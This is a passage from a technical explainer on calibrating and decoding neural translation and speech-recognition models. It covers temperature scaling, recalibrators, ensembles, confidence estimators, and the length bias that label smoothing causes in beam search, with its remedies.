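Smoothing added 0.55 BLEU on average to the softmax models and 0.04 to the entmax models. Entmax with hard targets beat the smoothed softmax in five of the six directions, although its calibration error was higher in all six (0.110 to 0.152, compared with 0.077 to 0.125 for the smoothed softmax). So neither better calibration nor a small probability for every word in the vocabulary can explain entmax's lead.

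The entmax formula suggests a different reason. If the reference token's score is at least 2 higher than every other score, its probability is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero, so training on a hard target stops widening the gap. With a softmax, the gap can grow without limit unless label smoothing is used. Entmax and label smoothing may both help because they limit this gap. Peters and Martins didn't test this, but it would explain why smoothing adds so little to an entmax translator.

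The overlap isn't complete, since smoothing still lowered the entmax model's share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 14.2% on a task that involved predicting how words are pronounced. The task had only 3,600 training words in each of 15 languages, and with so little data, limiting the scores may not be enough to prevent overfitting.

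## How to recalibrate a trained model

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities after training, when it is too late to use label smoothing. The simplest recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by the same number for every prediction.

### Temperature scaling

1. Set aside a few thousand sentences or recordings that the model didn't train on and that resemble those it will meet in use.
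2. Run the model on them with teacher forcing and keep its scores at every position.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average NLL when it divides all the scores.
4. Measure the ECE on different held-out data, with a separate check on the end token.
5. Divide the scores by T before the softmax whenever the model decodes.

The third step is easy because the loss has only one minimum. With b = 1/T, the loss at one position is

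L(b) = log Σ_j exp(b · l_j) − b · l_ref

where l_ref is the reference token's score. The slope of L is the average score under the model's own probabilities, minus l_ref. Its curvature is the variance of those scores, which is never negative. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a search between 0.01 and 100 that compares the loss at two points and discards the outer third of the interval next to the worse one. About 35 rounds narrow the interval to 0.0001. The paper calls the loss convex in log T, but it is convex in 1/T. The search still works, because it only needs a single minimum.

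The earlier model makes two-way choices with a confidence of 0.999 and gets 90% of them right. The best temperature is log 999 / log 9 ≈ 3.1, which lowers every confidence to 0.9 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.33. But one temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. If the model also made some choices with a confidence of 0.6 and got 70% of those right, the same temperature would lower their confidence to 0.53, further from the correct 0.7.

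The fitted temperature never changes a classifier's predictions or the result of greedy decoding, but it can change the output of beam search because the softmax normalises each step separately. Someone who only wants reliable confidence scores can avoid this by decoding at T = 1 and applying the fitted temperature afterwards.

### One temperature for six translation models

Kumar and Sarawagi compared a single temperature with their own, more elaborate recalibrator. The calibration errors below are weighted ECEs on correct prefixes, and GNMT is a recurrent design from Google:

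| Model | ECE (%), original | One temperature | Recalibrator | BLEU, original | One temperature | Recalibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| English to German, GNMT, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| English to German, GNMT, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| German to English, GNMT | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
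| German to English, simpler network | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| English to German, transformer, beam width 10 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| The same transformer, beam width 4 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 28.3 |

The paper reports that the single temperature lowered BLEU in five of the six models. That is true only if the transformer decodes with a beam width of 4, where it lost 0.1. At width 10 it gained 0.2, so only four models scored lower. None of the changes exceeds 0.2 BLEU, and the paper gives no measure of chance variation. The table is good evidence that a temperature fitted for calibration doesn't improve translations, but only weak evidence that it harms them.

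Recalibration nearly doubled the transformer's calibration error, from 2.9% to 5.4%, possibly because of the data used to fit the temperature. Kumar and Sarawagi used 2,000 examples, half of them from the training set, because their validation and test sets differed and they didn't want to overfit to the validation set. But a model is usually right more often on sentences it trained on. For an underconfident model like this transformer, including those sentences would make the fitted temperature too low and leave the model overconfident on new text. Fitting on several kinds of held-out text seems safer.

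### A temperature that depends on the context

Kumar and Sarawagi's recalibrator first corrects the end token, using the share of the source sentence that the decoder has already attended to. This coverage c is the fraction of source tokens whose attention weights, added up over all steps so far, exceed 0.35. The end token's log-probability becomes

log p(end) + log σ(w₁ · (c − w₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and w₁ and w₂ are numbers fitted on held-out data. At low coverage the added term is strongly negative, which makes an early stop less likely.

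For *Llegó la bruja verde*, beam search gave "the green witch arrived" a probability of 0.067 and "the witch arrived", which lacks the adjective, 0.065. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.8, the correction multiplies the full translation's end probability by 0.88 before renormalising, because that translation covers all four Spanish words. The shorter one covers only three, so its end probability is multiplied by 0.38. Applied at the final step, the correction lowers the probability of the full translation slightly, to 0.065, and that of the incomplete one to 0.039.

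The recalibrator then gives each token its own temperature:

1/T = g(a) · h(l′)

Here a is the entropy of the attention weights, l′ is the token's log-probability after the end-token correction, and g and h are tiny networks with three units per hidden layer. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, so T is always above 1. For the underconfident transformer, Kumar and Sarawagi found learning easier after adding 1 to both outputs, which puts 1/T between 1 and 4 and T below 1. Because the temperature depends on the token, a T above 1 may not flatten the distribution and a T below 1 may not sharpen it, as they always would if all tokens at a step shared one temperature. It still makes sense to check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before deciding whether to add the 1.

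Applying different temperatures to tokens at the same step can also change their order. For example, a token with a log-probability of −1.0 and a 1/T of 0.9 has a new score of −0.90, but a token with a log-probability of −1.2 and a 1/T of 0.7 now ranks higher, at −0.84. The recalibrator can therefore change the output of even greedy decoding.

For the recurrent models, the more complex method hardly improved calibration over a single temperature. In the Vietnamese model, it reduced the calibration error from 9.8% to 3.5%, compared with 3.8% for a single temperature. The advantage is clearer in BLEU, where that model gained 0.4 points and the two German-to-English models gained 0.3 and 0.2. The gap between expected and actual BLEU also shrank in all five recurrent models, from a range of 2.5–7.3 points to 0.9–3.4.

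The eight-layer English-to-German model was the exception, because recalibration lowered its test BLEU by 0.1 even though it more than halved its ECE. It was also the only model whose BLEU fell more with wide beams after recalibration, and at a width of 80 it scored 24.1 with or without recalibration. At the same width, recalibration raised the Vietnamese model's score from 23.1 to 23.7. These wide-beam scores may overstate the benefit of recalibration, because they come from validation data that also supplied some of the fitting examples.

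Kumar and Sarawagi didn't test the end-token correction separately, but it has only two parameters, so it is the natural part to try first. Computing coverage in a transformer requires choosing which of its many sets of attention weights to use.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the next-token probabilities of several models, typically copies of one architecture trained from different random starting points. The average stays confident where the models agree and is flatter where they disagree. Suppose one model gives "witch" 0.8 and "mage" 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.55 for "witch" and 0.45 for "mage", although each model gave its own first choice at least 0.7.

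An ensemble's highest probability can never exceed the average of its members' highest probabilities. Its accuracy, meanwhile, is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore corrects overconfident models but makes underconfident ones worse, which is what Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, found for transformers translating between English and German:

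| Model | English to German, BLEU | ECE (%) | German to English, BLEU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, single (average) | 27.45 | 3.47 | 30.98 | 2.33 |
| Smoothed, ensemble of seven | 28.82 | 6.81 | 32.98 | 5.71 |
| Hard targets, single (average) | 27.10 | 3.70 | 30.57 | 4.92 |
| Hard targets, ensemble of seven | 28.67 | 1.02 | 32.74 | 1.50 |
| One model distilled from the hard-target ensemble | 28.32 | 1.05 | 31.84 | 1.50 |

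The single models trained with label smoothing were underconfident in their top predictions, and averaging seven of them roughly doubled the calibration error. The single models trained on hard targets were overconfident, and averaging them removed most of the error. The smoothed ensembles still had slightly higher BLEU scores, so smoothing remains reasonable for an ensemble whose probabilities won't be used as confidence estimates.

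Running seven models takes about seven times as much computation as running one. Distillation avoids this by training one new model, the student, on the ensemble's averaged predictions. Half of the student's loss comes from the reference and half from the ensemble. Reich and colleagues smoothed the reference half with α = 0.1. If the reference word is "witch" and the ensemble gives "witch" 0.7 and "sorceress" 0.3, the student's combined target is about 0.8 for "witch" and 0.15 for "sorceress". Like label smoothing, this leaves some probability for other words, but here it goes mostly to words that fit the context.

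Storing the ensemble's full distribution for every training token would have taken about 17 terabytes. Keeping only the 64 most probable tokens at each position reduced this to 64 gigabytes. The students beat the single smoothed models by about 0.9 BLEU in both directions and were much better calibrated. An ensemble of three was enough for most of this improvement. Its English-to-German student scored 28.25 BLEU with an ECE of 1.15%, but producing that one model still took four training runs.

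An ensemble takes less compute to train if it uses three snapshots from a single training run, saved as the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. For English to German, this lowered the ECE from 3.7% to 1.1%, but BLEU stayed at about 27.0, while an ensemble of three separately trained models reached 28.5. The snapshots are therefore a good substitute for separate models when improving calibration, but not when improving translation quality.

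Reich and colleagues also combined ensembles with temperature scaling, but only for finding names of people, places and organisations in German text. On that task, temperature scaling lowered a single model's calibration error from 8.5% to 4.1%, slightly below the 4.3% of an unscaled ensemble of nine models. They conclude that temperature scaling did not surpass ensembles, which is true of accuracy but not of calibration error. Scaling the ensemble as well lowered its error to 3.4%. Scaling with a temperature below 1 might also correct the calibration of the smoothed translation ensembles, but they didn't try it.

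### Confidence estimators for speech recognition

A separate confidence estimator learns to predict whether each token or word in the recogniser's transcript is correct, without changing the recogniser. It trains on transcripts aligned with references and labelled word by word as right or wrong.

Jia and Van hamme built a very small one in 2026, with about 600 parameters. It takes eight numbers per token: the token's score, its rank at that step, the summed scores of the tokens before it and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. The rank lets it raise the confidence of tokens that beam search kept although they weren't the first choice. Here is the token-level ECE for the test sets described earlier:

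| Test recordings | Recogniser's own probabilities (%) | Estimator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| Volunteers' recordings, estimator trained on audiobooks | 15.99 | 9.54 |
| Volunteers' recordings, estimator trained on similar ones | 15.99 | 2.26 |
| English dinner-party conversation | 13.63 | 1.93 |
| Dutch speech | 1.46 | 0.15 |

The training data make a large difference. On the volunteers' recordings, the same small network cut the error by 40% when trained on audiobooks and by 86% when trained on similar recordings.

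Good calibration is not enough for finding errors. If 5% of words are wrong and an estimator gives every word a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the wrong words from the correct ones. A better measure for this purpose is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct word gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme's estimator barely changed AUC-ROC for tokens (from 0.919 to 0.923) and lowered it for words (from 0.931 to 0.899).

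Larger estimators can detect errors better. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) changed the output layer of a copy of Whisper to produce a single number between 0 and 1. The copy takes the recording and the finished transcript as input and outputs a confidence for each word. They fine-tuned it on about 1,700 hours of volunteers' recordings and tested it on nine datasets, eight of them from other sources. The large version raised the AUC-ROC from 0.783 to 0.922 on clean audiobooks and beat Whisper's own probabilities on all nine datasets.

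Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a conventional estimator with 96 million parameters. They describe it as consistently better than Whisper's probabilities, but its AUC-ROC was worse on five of the nine datasets, including all three non-English ones. The fine-tuned large Whisper avoided this weakness, probably because it was trained on far more kinds of speech, but it needs a second pass through a large network. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report an ECE, so its scores may still need calibrating before being read as probabilities.

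Huo and colleagues used a small network to flag tokens that Whisper was probably overconfident about, and raised the temperature only for those. In heavy noise, this lowered the ECE from 8.6% to 3.6% and the share of confidently wrong tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. Choosing one temperature for each noise level lowered the ECE only to 8.2%. But only about 30% of the flagged tokens were actually overconfident, and the method made Whisper only slightly better at separating right tokens from wrong ones.

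### Finding errors in translations

Dinh and Niehues score a translated word by adding up the probabilities of the leading alternatives. To find these, they sort the probabilities and cut the list at the last large drop, which for text translation means a drop of more than 0.1 and more than 30% of the higher value. If "witch" has a probability of 0.45, "sorceress" 0.40 and "mage" 0.10, the last such drop comes after "sorceress", so either of the first two words gets a confidence of 0.85. Over 14 tests on translation, summarisation and question answering, this score had an average correlation with quality of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for the output's probability and 0.22 for average entropy.

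Sarti and colleagues compared several ways of finding wrong tokens in translations from three models. Their main measure, average precision, summarises what share of the flagged tokens are wrong as the threshold varies:

| Method | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | not tested |
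| XCOMET-XXL, yes-or-no labels | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XXL, error probabilities | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The dropout method runs the translator ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much each token's log-probability varies. XCOMET-XXL is a separate model with 10.7 billion parameters, trained on human error annotations. Most people use its yes-or-no labels, which miss many errors. In translations from English to Italian, the labels from the two sizes of XCOMET caught only 26% to 32% of the wrong tokens. When its error probabilities were used instead, XCOMET-XXL was the best method for all three translators.

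Language models can also state their confidence in words. Marashian and colleagues asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B to rate each word of a translation on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". Llama3-70B's ratings were better than entropy at detecting errors, with an F1 score of 0.17 against 0.13, but they were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9% against 5%. Aya23's ratings were worse than entropy at detecting errors. All these F1 scores are low, so none of the methods would be reliable enough to replace a human check.

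### Whether highlighted errors help people

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody would know in practice, about half of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly and about half of the errors went unflagged. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, so a threshold that works for one recogniser may fail for another.

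Thirty-six people then corrected Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings, which they could play only once. They removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with moderate highlighting, and 45% when a higher threshold highlighted 13% to 21% of the words. None of these differences was statistically significant. Editors who can replay the audio might make better use of the highlights.

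Better error detection may not solve the problem. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators edit machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from XCOMET-XXL, the dropout method or earlier human editors. No type of highlighting, including the human one, made editing consistently faster. Highlights seemed to speed up work on social media posts and slow it down on medical texts. With only three translators for each language and type of highlighting, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have shown a large one.

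### Ranking hypotheses or flagging errors

A method for ranking hypotheses should improve BLEU or WER at the beam width in use, regardless of its effect on ECE. For an existing encoder-decoder, the options that need the least compute are the end-token correction and a temperature chosen to optimize BLEU or WER, rather than NLL, on validation data. If there is enough compute for several training runs, distilling an ensemble of unsmoothed models looks better. Its gain of about 0.9 BLEU is at least twice what Kumar and Sarawagi got from recalibration, though the two experiments used different models.

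*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* adjusts large language models that translate more directly, by training them so that their log-probabilities correlate with scores from a quality model. The training data consisted of 16 scored translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences. After training, beam search with a width of 5 did about as well as sampling 100 translations and using a quality model to pick the best. In a human comparison of 200 English-to-Chinese translations, the new model won 106 times and lost 32. Correlation ignores scale, so this training improves the ranking of translations without making the probabilities match the rate of correct words.

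A separate estimator is better than a single temperature for flagging errors, because it can use evidence that a temperature can't. In speech recognition, the large fine-tuned Whisper has the strongest results on unfamiliar recordings, while Jia and Van hamme's small network suits systems that have little computing power but whose training data matches the recordings they will process. In translation, XCOMET's error probabilities are the best of the methods that Sarti and colleagues compared, and entropy is a fallback that needs little computation.

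Calibration still matters for setting the threshold. If checking a word takes one second and a missed error wastes ten, flagging every word with a confidence below 0.9 saves time on average. That rule only works if about 10% of the words with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong.

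## How to decode a smoothed model without losing length

A model that fits its smoothed targets perfectly gives the next token a probability of only about 0.9, even when no other token is possible. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) showed in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* that this biases beam search towards short outputs, because each extra token lowers the output's probability by about a tenth. Unsmoothed models also tend to favour short outputs, so undoing the smoothing only partly corrects the bias.

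### The cost of each token

Let t(k) be the true probability of token k, meaning the share of translators who would write it next. A perfectly fitted model with smoothing strength α and a vocabulary of V tokens learns

p(k) = (1 − α) · t(k) + α/V

For any word a translator might plausibly write, α/V is too small to matter. Taking logarithms and adding them up over the n tokens of an output, including the end token, gives

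log p(y | x) ≈ log t(y | x) + n · log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, the last term subtracts 0.105 nats per token, which is enough to change the result for *Llegó la bruja verde*. If the probabilities given earlier are the true ones, "the green witch arrived" has probability 0.067 and "the witch arrived" has 0.065. The full translation has five tokens and the incomplete one has four, so smoothing multiplies the first probability by 0.9⁵ and the second by 0.9⁴, which leaves 0.040 and 0.043. A beam of width 2 finds both and now returns the incomplete translation, while greedy decoding still produces the full one.

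### An upper limit on length

The same formula limits how long the most probable output can be. The end token has a probability of at least α/V at the first step, so with α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the empty output has a log-probability of at least log 0.000003125 = −12.68. No token can have a probability above 1 − α + α/V, so an output of n tokens has a log-probability of at most n · log 0.900003 = −0.1054n. Since 12.68 / 0.1054 ≈ 120.3, the empty output is more probable than any translation of more than 120 tokens, for any source sentence.

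| α | Cost per token (nats) | Longest output that can beat the empty one, 32,000 tokens | The same, 30 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 260 | 129 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 120 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 32 | 13 |

The limit for a character recogniser at α = 0.1 is only about ten English words.

This argument assumes that the model fits its targets perfectly, smoothing spreads α evenly over a vocabulary that includes the end token, the search finds the most probable output, and nothing adjusts the scores for length. Neighbourhood smoothing breaks the second assumption because it gives the end token no probability until the last two characters. The limit then disappears, although each character still lowers the output's log-probability by 0.105 nats.

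Real models don't fit their targets perfectly. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, trained a German-to-English transformer with α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A perfect fit would keep every token's log-probability above −12.6, but the least likely first word had −17.67. The end token had −9.41, which is about 25 times the theoretical minimum probability, so the empty output can score higher than translations much shorter than 120 tokens.

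### Empty outputs with and without smoothing

Shi and colleagues work through the example of a 20-word translation. Without smoothing, their German-to-English model gave reference tokens an average log-probability of −0.40, so such a translation scores about −8.0, above the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the average was −0.51, so the translation scores −10.2 and falls below the empty output, at −9.41.

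They trained models for four translation directions and decoded 200 test sentences in each with a beam width of 512:

| Direction | Empty outputs, hard targets | Empty outputs, smoothed | Log-probability per reference token, hard | The same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.0% | 52.5% | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| English to German | 42.5% | 52.5% | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0% | 3.0% | −0.61 | −0.72 |
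| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5% | 1.0% | −0.47 | −0.57 |

Smoothing lowered scores by 0.10 or 0.11 nats per token in every translation direction, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Between German and English, it also made the end token slightly less probable at the first step, so the extra empty outputs came from lower scores for real translations. But most of the empty outputs also occurred without smoothing. The differences for Chinese and Japanese are one or two sentences and could be due to chance.

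Smoothing had a larger effect on the smaller datasets that Peters and Martins used. They counted how often the empty output was more probable than the translation found with a beam of width 5. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the average rate across six translation directions from 12% to 37%, and the rate for English to Romanian from 4% to 47%. The entmax models with hard targets had this problem in less than 1% of cases, because they can give the end token a probability of exactly zero.

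Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, found that smoothing had essentially no effect on the length of beam search output. They trained on about 206,000 German-to-English and 231,000 Chinese-to-English pairs, averaged three runs and decoded without any length correction. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) suggests that 10% smoothing may be too weak to change the most probable output, but Peters and Martins's results make that doubtful as a general rule. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments measured different things, since an empty output can have the highest score and still never appear if the beam drops it at the first step.

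Random samples from Riley and Chiang's smoothed models were slightly longer than the references, while those from the unsmoothed models were slightly shorter. This also fits the formula, since at the end of a sentence smoothing moves about a tenth of the probability from the end token to other words, so some samples continue past that point. Earlier in the sentence, smoothing adds only α/V to the probability of stopping at each step. Smoothing can therefore lengthen the average sample while shortening the most probable output.

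Empty outputs occur across architectures and in models trained without label smoothing. Using exact search, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found in *MAP's not dead yet* that the empty output was the most probable one for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese-to-English translator and 70.7% of prompts to LLaMA-7B, a large language model. The rates were 16% and 7.7% for two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a little noise in the training data can make the empty output most probable even in a perfect model, just as copied source sentences can. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues had removed every pair with an empty side from their German-English data.

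### One end token for every length

Shi and colleagues found a second cause in the end token. All sentences end with the same token, so a single vector has to produce a probability near zero at the start of a long sentence and near one at its end. If translation lengths are hard to predict, the model assigns some probability to lengths that never occur in training, including zero.

They tested this by removing sentence pairs with unusual length ratios from the English-to-German data and training without smoothing. Keeping only the most common 75% of target lengths for each source length lowered the share of empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping 50% lowered it to 1%. The filter may also have removed bad translations, which could explain part of the drop. The 75% set also had almost the same uncertainty about length as the Japanese-to-Chinese data, where only 2% of outputs were empty,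 so something besides length uncertainty must contribute.

The more direct experiment gave each length its own end token. A target sentence of seven tokens ended with a special token for length seven, and the decoder could stop after seven tokens only by producing that one. This added 512 tokens to the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues smoothed the other targets with α = 0.1 but not the end tokens:

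| Direction | Empty outputs, one end token | Empty outputs, length-specific | Output length / reference length, one end token | The same, length-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| English to German | 52.5% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The experiment changed two things at once, but removing smoothing from the end tokens is unlikely to explain the fall in empty outputs to 2.5%, since removing smoothing altogether left 43% of outputs empty. More likely, the end token for length zero was never the correct answer in training, so every update could lower its score. The non-empty outputs were still too short at this beam width, and Shi and colleagues don't report whether the translations improved.

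Sentences that stop halfway are a related problem. A model ranks a complete reference above a truncated version only if the end token at the cut-off point is less probable than the whole rest of the sentence. If 20 tokens remain, each with a log-probability of −0.40, the end token's probability must be below 0.0003. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, checked every cut-off point in the references and found that the shorter version was more probable at 34% to 56% of them, depending on the model.

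They then switched off label smoothing and fine-tuned the models with an extra loss that applies only where the cut-off version scores higher than the full one, or nearly as high. The rate fell to 3% in the best case and 17% in the worst, and perplexity hardly changed. Translations improved only with beams much wider than usual.

### Subtracting the smoothing

The correction that Liang and colleagues propose needs no retraining. It reverses the smoothing formula at every decoding step:

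1. Compute the softmax probabilities as usual.
2. Subtract a constant δ from each one. In theory, δ should be α/V.
3. Set any negative results to zero.
4. Divide by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one again.
5. Use their logarithms in beam search.

In the earlier example with a 60:40 split between "witch" and "sorceress", a perfectly fitted model with α = 0.1 gives "witch" a probability of 0.540003, "sorceress" 0.360003 and every other word 0.000003. Subtracting 0.000003 from each probability leaves 0.54, 0.36 and zeros, and dividing by 0.9 restores 0.6 and 0.4.

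Subtracting the same number from every token leaves their order unchanged, so greedy decoding gives the same output. As with temperature, only comparisons between whole hypotheses can change. Liang and colleagues tested the correction on transformers translating from English, with α = 0.1, 32,000 tokens and no length normalisation. The table gives BLEU scores:

| Target language | Beam width | Hard targets | Smoothed | δ = 0.1/V | δ = 1/V | δ = 10/V | δ = 100/V |
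|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Czech | 200 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| German | 4 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| German | 200 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| French | 200 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 4 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
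| Chinese | 200 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

At a beam width of 4, the correction raised scores by at most 0.3 BLEU. At width 200, it raised them by 0.2 to 0.9 BLEU with the theoretical value of δ and by 0.7 to 2.8 with the best value for each language. The corrected models still scored lower at width 200 than the uncorrected models did at width 4, so the correction reduces the drop in BLEU from a very wide beam but does not justify using one.

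Figures from Shi and colleagues suggest why larger values of δ help. Their German-to-English model gave the empty output a probability of about 0.00008. Subtracting 0.1/V would remove only 4% of that, but subtracting 10/V would reduce it to zero. Subtracting 10/V also does more than undo smoothing, because it removes every unlikely continuation. Subtracting 100/V would remove any token with a probability below 0.3%, which could exclude a rare name.

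The models trained on hard targets also lost 0.8 to 3.8 BLEU when the beam widened to 200, compared with 1.1 to 5.8 for the smoothed ones. This seems to contradict *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, where smoothing protected a transformer against a beam of width 100. Liang and colleagues used a beam twice as wide and decoded without length normalisation, so the two results may depend on the decoding setup. Either result is worth checking with your own decoder before you rely on it.

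### Underconfidence about whole translations

Liang and colleagues also measured set-level calibration, which compares the total probability of the 200 translations in the beam with how often the reference is among them. For English to German:

| Model | Total probability | Sets containing the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Smoothed | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| Smoothed, δ = 0.1/V | 0.067 | 0.136 |
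| Smoothed, δ = 10/V | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Smoothed, δ = 100/V | 0.179 | 0.133 |

The smoothed model was badly underconfident. It gave these sets less than a quarter of the probability a calibrated model would have given them, and the English-to-French results were similar. Yet smoothing improved calibration in the token-level tests described earlier.

Both findings can be right. A small shortfall in each token's probability becomes a large one over a whole sentence. Over 25 tokens, an average shortfall of 6% is enough to reduce the sentence's probability to a quarter of what it should be. The two tests also emphasize different sentences. A beam is most likely to contain the reference when the sentence is predictable, and in those sentences smoothing gives the right words too little probability. In a token-level test, predictable words share a confidence bin with harder ones on which the model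 is too confident, so the errors partly cancel. Peters and Martins point out that token-level ECE also doesn't measure the extra probability that smoothing gives to unlikely tokens.

Liang and colleagues didn't measure token-level ECE after the correction. The correction moves the probabilities back towards those of an unsmoothed model, so it could make individual tokens overconfident again. A system that displays word confidences can search with the corrected probabilities and display the uncorrected ones.

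### Length normalisation and word rewards

Length normalisation is an older and more common remedy. It divides the log-probability of each hypothesis by its number of tokens, which turns the formula for a smoothed model into

(1/n) log p(y | x) ≈ (1/n) log t(y | x) + log(1 − α)

The last term is now the same for every hypothesis, so the smoothing penalty no longer affects the ranking. In the witch example, the full translation scores −3.23 / 5 = −0.65 and the incomplete one scores −3.16 / 4 = −0.79, so the full one ranks higher again. A word reward, which adds a constant γ for every token, also cancels the penalty if γ = 0.105.

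The rewards that work best are much larger than that. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tuned γ on about 1,000 sentences per model, raising it when outputs were too short and lowering it when they were too long. The results ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, depending on the language pair and the beam width. Their description of the training mentions no label smoothing, so these models apparently needed a large reward for other reasons. These are the BLEU scores at the narrowest and widest beams they tried:

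| Direction | Beam width | No correction | Word reward | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 10 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| Russian to English | 1,000 | 3.7 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
| German to English | 10 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| German to English | 75 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| French to English | 10 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| French to English | 200 | 19.4 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| English to French | 10 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
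| English to French | 200 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Both methods prevented most of the drop in score from wide beams. They slightly lowered the English-to-French score at width 10, where the uncorrected outputs were already 3% too long. Stahlberg and Byrne saw the same effect in a model whose outputs had the right length at width 10, where normalisation lowered BLEU from 37.0 to 36.3. Exact search with normalisation reached 36.4, so fixing the length doesn't make the most probable output the best one. A minimum length works less well, because when they required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the outputs with the highest model scores were only slightly longer than the minimum.

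Normalisation also changes when the search can safely stop. A raw log-probability can only fall as a hypothesis grows, so the search can stop once a finished hypothesis scores higher than all the others. An average can rise, so a longer hypothesis may still overtake a finished one. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) tested a stopping rule that allows for this on Chinese-to-English translation. With beam widths around 15, it raised BLEU from 34.1 with normalisation alone to 35.0. A reward that stops growing at a length predicted from the source sentence scored 35.8.

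Speech recognition still uses length normalisation. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) applies it to an encoder-decoder, dividing each output's score by its length raised to a tunable power. The printed formula divides the probability itself, which would favour short outputs if the power is positive, so an implementation has to divide the log-probability instead.

Subtracting δ probably helps less if the decoder already normalises fully by length, because normalisation cancels the same penalty. Liang and colleagues didn't test the two together.

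### Coverage terms

Length corrections treat all words alike, so they can reward padding as much as a missing adjective. A coverage term uses attention to check whether the decoder has used the whole input. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) combines it with a milder form of length normalisation:

score = log p(y | x) / ((5 + n)^a / 6^a) + b · Σ_i log(min(A_i, 1))

Here a and b set the strengths of the two corrections, and A_i is the total attention that source word i has received. (The paper uses α for the length exponent, which is unrelated to smoothing strength.) If *verde* has received only 0.2 in total and b = 0.2, it adds 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.32 to the score, which would be enough to rank "the witch arrived" below the full translation.

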